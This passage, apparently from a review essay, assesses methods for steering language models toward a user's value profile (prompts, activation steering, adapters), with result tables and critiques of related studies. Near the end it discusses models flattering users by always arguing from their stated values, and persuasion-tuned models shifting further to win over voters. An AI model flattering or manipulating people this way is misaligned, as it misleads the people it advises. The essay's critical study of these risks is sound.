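The simplest method is a prompt that names and defines the two target values and tells the model to put them ahead of the low-priority values. The second method changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran the model on pairs of short answers, one expressing a value and one not, and extracted the typical difference in activations. Adding this difference while the model writes pushes the answer towards the value. The third method uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. They trained one adapter per value on about 137 pairs of answers, teaching the model to favour the answer that expressed the value.

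They tested the methods mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using 132 held-out scenarios. A second language model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The main measure is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores for the values relevant to the scenario. It is 1 if the answer ranks the values in the same order as the user does, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Another model judged how logical the answer was.

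| Method | Match with the profile | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All nineteen values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Activations alone | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Adapters alone | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Selected values and activations | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and adapters | 0.52 | 3.41 |

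Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made no difference to the match. The prompts ranked in the same order with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With Qwen3-8B, another small model, the prompt with selected values reached 0.54 alone and only 0.59 with adapters, so a model that follows instructions well may need little more than the prompt.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh credit the gain over the full profile to choosing the values that matter for the query, but one of their own tests suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When they removed the low-priority values from the prompt and left only the top two, the match fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as with the full profile of nineteen values. The advantage appeared only when the prompt also named the relevant values to play down.

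Self-enhancement values were the hardest group to match. With the best method, users who put power–dominance first reached 0.41, compared with 0.61 for those who put nature first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that self-enhancement values conflict with the cautious, prosocial habits the model acquired in training. But steering moved the answers at least as far for the power–dominance users, who started at −0.04 and gained 0.45, as for the nature users, who started at 0.24 and gained 0.37. The power–dominance users ended up lower because the unsteered model already suited the nature users better.

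Other models differ in how far prompts shift their answers. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) used prompts to steer ten models towards or away from 32 values, rights and duties. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to their defaults on benevolence and universalism even when told to reject these values strongly, whereas Grok-4 and Gemma 3 shifted a lot in both directions. When a prompt set five values at different strengths, the strongest one dominated the answer. A model is therefore unlikely to balance nineteen values, which is a good reason to target only a few in each query.

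### Matching a profile and matching a person

Poole and Jahanbakhsh want the priorities in an answer to reflect the priorities in the user's profile, and by that standard their method works. They state that they don't aim to predict users' choices or to maximise agreement with users' decisions. Their test never involves the person behind the profile, so shuffling the 152 profiles among their owners would change only the demographics figure in the table. The results show that developers can control which values a model expresses, but they don't show whether the questionnaire measures anything.

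The comparison also lacks a baseline that gives everyone the average person's profile. Most people rank caring above dominance, so that profile would match many users fairly well. It would probably do worse on these 152 people, whom the researchers chose for being unusual. Ordinary users are more alike, so some of the benefit of steering for them might come from values that nearly everybody shares.

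In one study, 52 people rated the logic of the answers more leniently than the language model had, giving an average of 3.88 to answers with adapters and 4.10 to unsteered ones. In another, 51 participants filled in the values questionnaire and then rated how strongly ten answers expressed particular values. For the values that the system had selected for them, the average was 4.44 without steering and 4.62 with the prompt. This difference of 0.19 (before rounding) on a six-point scale is statistically significant but small. These participants did not see answers from the two stronger methods, so nobody knows how much more a human reader would notice with those.

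These participants weren't judging as users, either. They were told to ignore whether a value mattered to them and whether they agreed with the advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh reason that if users were asked whether an answer reflects their values, their replies would also depend on the answer's other qualities. This approach is sensible for checking the automatic ratings, which correlated at 0.48 with the human ones. Such ratings need some check like this because Kim and colleagues found that different language models rating the same text disagree 48% of the time about whether it supports or opposes a value.

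*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the person. The researchers had 681 people complete the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire and rate how similar chatbot answers were to their own thoughts. They had first asked GPT-4o to write answers that each expressed a particular value, but only 11.25% aligned with the intended value. An answer can evidently express benevolence without appealing especially to benevolent people, perhaps because most people like a kind answer.

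Han and colleagues then used 520 answers written without any value in mind. Of the 5,200 correlations between agreement with an answer and a value score, 549 were significant and larger than 0.3 in size. With an average of 46 raters per answer, chance alone would produce about 220 of that size. A true correlation of 0.2 would usually go undetected in samples this small, so many weaker links may exist. Still, a value score was rarely a strong predictor of whether someone would agree with a given answer.

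In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let people choose between advisers built from their own value scores. Each participant (121 in total) saw eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the option favoured by the participant's higher-scoring value and argued from that value. Another recommended the same option but argued from the competing value. The third argued from the higher-scoring value but recommended the opposite option. Participants chose this last adviser most often, 40% of the time.

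This doesn't show that people want their values respected and their decisions challenged, because the researchers inferred each participant's favoured option from their value scores, and they say explicitly that they don't use the scores to predict what participants would decide. Someone with a high benevolence score may have wanted to stay at home and prepare, and so may have agreed with the adviser who was counted as disagreeing. Participants also had only a slight preference for advisers who argued from their preferred value. They chose one about 71% of the time, compared with the 67% expected from random choices, since two of the three advisers argued from that value.

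A direct test would ask each user to choose among three unlabelled answers, one steered by their own value scores, one by the average person's and one by a stranger's. If users didn't prefer the answer steered by their own scores, the steering would have failed to capture their preferences even though it matched their scores.

### Whether steered models link values to behaviour as people do

A model told that Ben values tradition has to infer other things about him, such as how he votes or whether he gives to charity. It could be right about the direction of the link between valuing tradition and each behavior but greatly overestimate its strength.

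Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, examined the links between values and behaviour in seven open models. They told each model to imagine being a person who greatly values one thing, such as power, and had it answer a values questionnaire and five questionnaires about behaviour and personality. They then calculated how each value correlated with each behaviour across a mixture of these simulated people, and compared the results with correlations from human studies. Agreement between the two sets of correlations, averaged over the five questionnaires, ranged from 0.46 to 0.68 depending on the model. It was higher for everyday behaviour (0.73 on average) than for helpfulness (0.39).

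This comparison measures only the pattern of the links, not their strength. Suppose three values correlate with giving to charity at 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in people, and at 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4 in a model. Agreement would be a perfect 1, although the strongest value explains 4% of the variance in giving among people and 64% in the model. The simulated population also makes strong links likely because it includes people with a single extreme priority, whereas about half of real people have no dominant value.

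The study also gave models a completed questionnaire, which is what real users supply, instead of a sentence about one value. Average agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.42, though results varied widely by model. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire (0.68), while Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) studied misinformation rather than values, using models to simulate the answers of particular survey respondents from their attitudes, behaviour and personal networks. Believing a false story and sharing it were much more closely related in the simulated answers than in the real ones. Regressions on the simulated answers also explained far more variance, and the models did not reproduce the ways in which real people depart from their profiles.

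Evidence from moral foundations mostly points the same way. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) told twelve models to endorse or reject a moral outlook and then gave them the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. Endorsing rather than rejecting the authority foundation moved the models an average of 6.8 points towards the authoritarian end. In the American data of Clifford and colleagues, no foundation score shared more than 6% of its variance with ideology, a correlation of about 0.25. Even people four standard deviations apart on authority should therefore differ by only about one standard deviation in ideology. For that difference to equal 6.8 points, people's scores would have to vary more than if they were spread evenly over the whole axis. The link between authority and politics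 is therefore probably too strong in the models, although an axis about authority may be more closely related to this foundation than a general question about ideology.

Yuan and colleagues have human data for two outlooks, utilitarianism (doing whatever brings the greatest overall benefit) and deontology (following moral duties and rules). The table shows how far those who endorsed each outlook were from those who rejected it. Positive numbers mean that those who endorsed it were further right or more authoritarian.

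| Outlook and axis | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, economic | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Utilitarianism, social | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| Deontology, economic | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| Deontology, social | −1.5 | −0.7 |

The gaps run in the same direction for the models and for people, and only the first is clearly larger for the models. With 30 people in each group, the human figures are imprecise. The models also endorsed all the items or rejected all of them, whereas the researchers grouped people by the majority of their answers, which should make the gaps between people smaller.

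Changing activations can distort the links between values in other ways. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) tried to raise Gemma 4's loyalty score, on a scale from 6 to 36. Loyalty rose by 5.7 points, but authority rose by 8.4 and care fell by 7.7. In their sample of 1,282 Norwegians, people whose loyalty scores are 5.7 points higher average about 3.7 points higher on authority and 1.9 points higher on care. Compared with this pattern, steering raised authority too much and moved care in the wrong direction. Andersen and Dichas built their steering direction from a single pair of sentences, which may be why it worked so much worse than the one Poole and Jahanbakhsh built from many.

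A prompt worked better. It briefly described a typical Norwegian survey respondent, without giving any scores, and brought three of the six models 44% to 77% closer to the Norwegian average, measured by squared distance. The other three models didn't respond properly to the questions. Andersen and Dichas asked each question in a new conversation, so they couldn't check whether a model's foundation scores were correlated as they are in people.

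The exaggeration can also take the form of stereotypes. Han and colleagues report that GPT-4o overstated the differences between men and women in conformity and tradition, and between the political left and right in several values. A developer who gives a model both demographics and value scores may therefore find that it fills gaps in the scores with stereotypes of the group. Giving the model itself a values questionnaire may not reveal the problem, since *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that models' answers to such questionnaires are a poor guide to what they do.

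### The practical case for value scores

The best argument for value scores is that users can read and correct them. For example, a user who sees that the system ranks caring first and money last can change the order if it is wrong. The scores also work for new users, who have no past ratings for a system to learn from. Because the system selects the values relevant to each query, one questionnaire can serve for both a family quarrel and a career decision.

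Steering may benefit only a small share of conversations. Of the 10,000 chatbot requests that Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled, 92 asked for personal advice, and only 23 of those involved a value conflict. They counted only opening messages, so they will have missed conflicts that emerged later. Conversations with value conflicts may also matter more to users than their number suggests.

### The practical case against

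Value scores look more exact than they are. In the bakery example, caring is one of Ben's two targets, so the prompt tells the model that he "STRONGLY values" it. Yet he gave the caring items an average of 3 out of 6, which means that the people they describe are only a little like him. Self-direction would replace caring as a target if he changed just two of his twelve answers, one about caring from 4 to 2 and one about self-direction from 1 to 3. The prompt would then say that Ben strongly values his independence and that caring for others is a low priority.

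The scores may not stay accurate, either. According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards personal concerns. If a system updated a user's scores after conversations, the new scores could reflect the system's own influence.

Steering also risks flattering people. A questionnaire records the values users say they hold, and an adviser that always argues from those values will seldom give them a reason to reconsider. In the residency scenario, Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the profile of someone who puts achievement and self-direction first. The model recommended staying with the neighbours and the twins when it had no personal information or only demographics, but it recommended leaving under every method that used the value scores. This person may have decided to leave anyway, but they may also have asked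 because they were worried about the neighbours, and the steered answer could have led them to set that worry aside.

A profile that helps a system advise someone also helps anybody who wants to persuade them. Yuan and colleagues found that models usually shifted more politically when they played a strategist trying to win over a voter with a given moral outlook than when they answered for themselves. For authority, the social shift grew from 6.8 points to 9.3. Poole and Jahanbakhsh accept that no change to their method can remove this danger, because advice that fits a person's values is likely to be more persuasive. They recommend that developers get consent that users can withdraw, and tell users when an answer has been tailored to their values.
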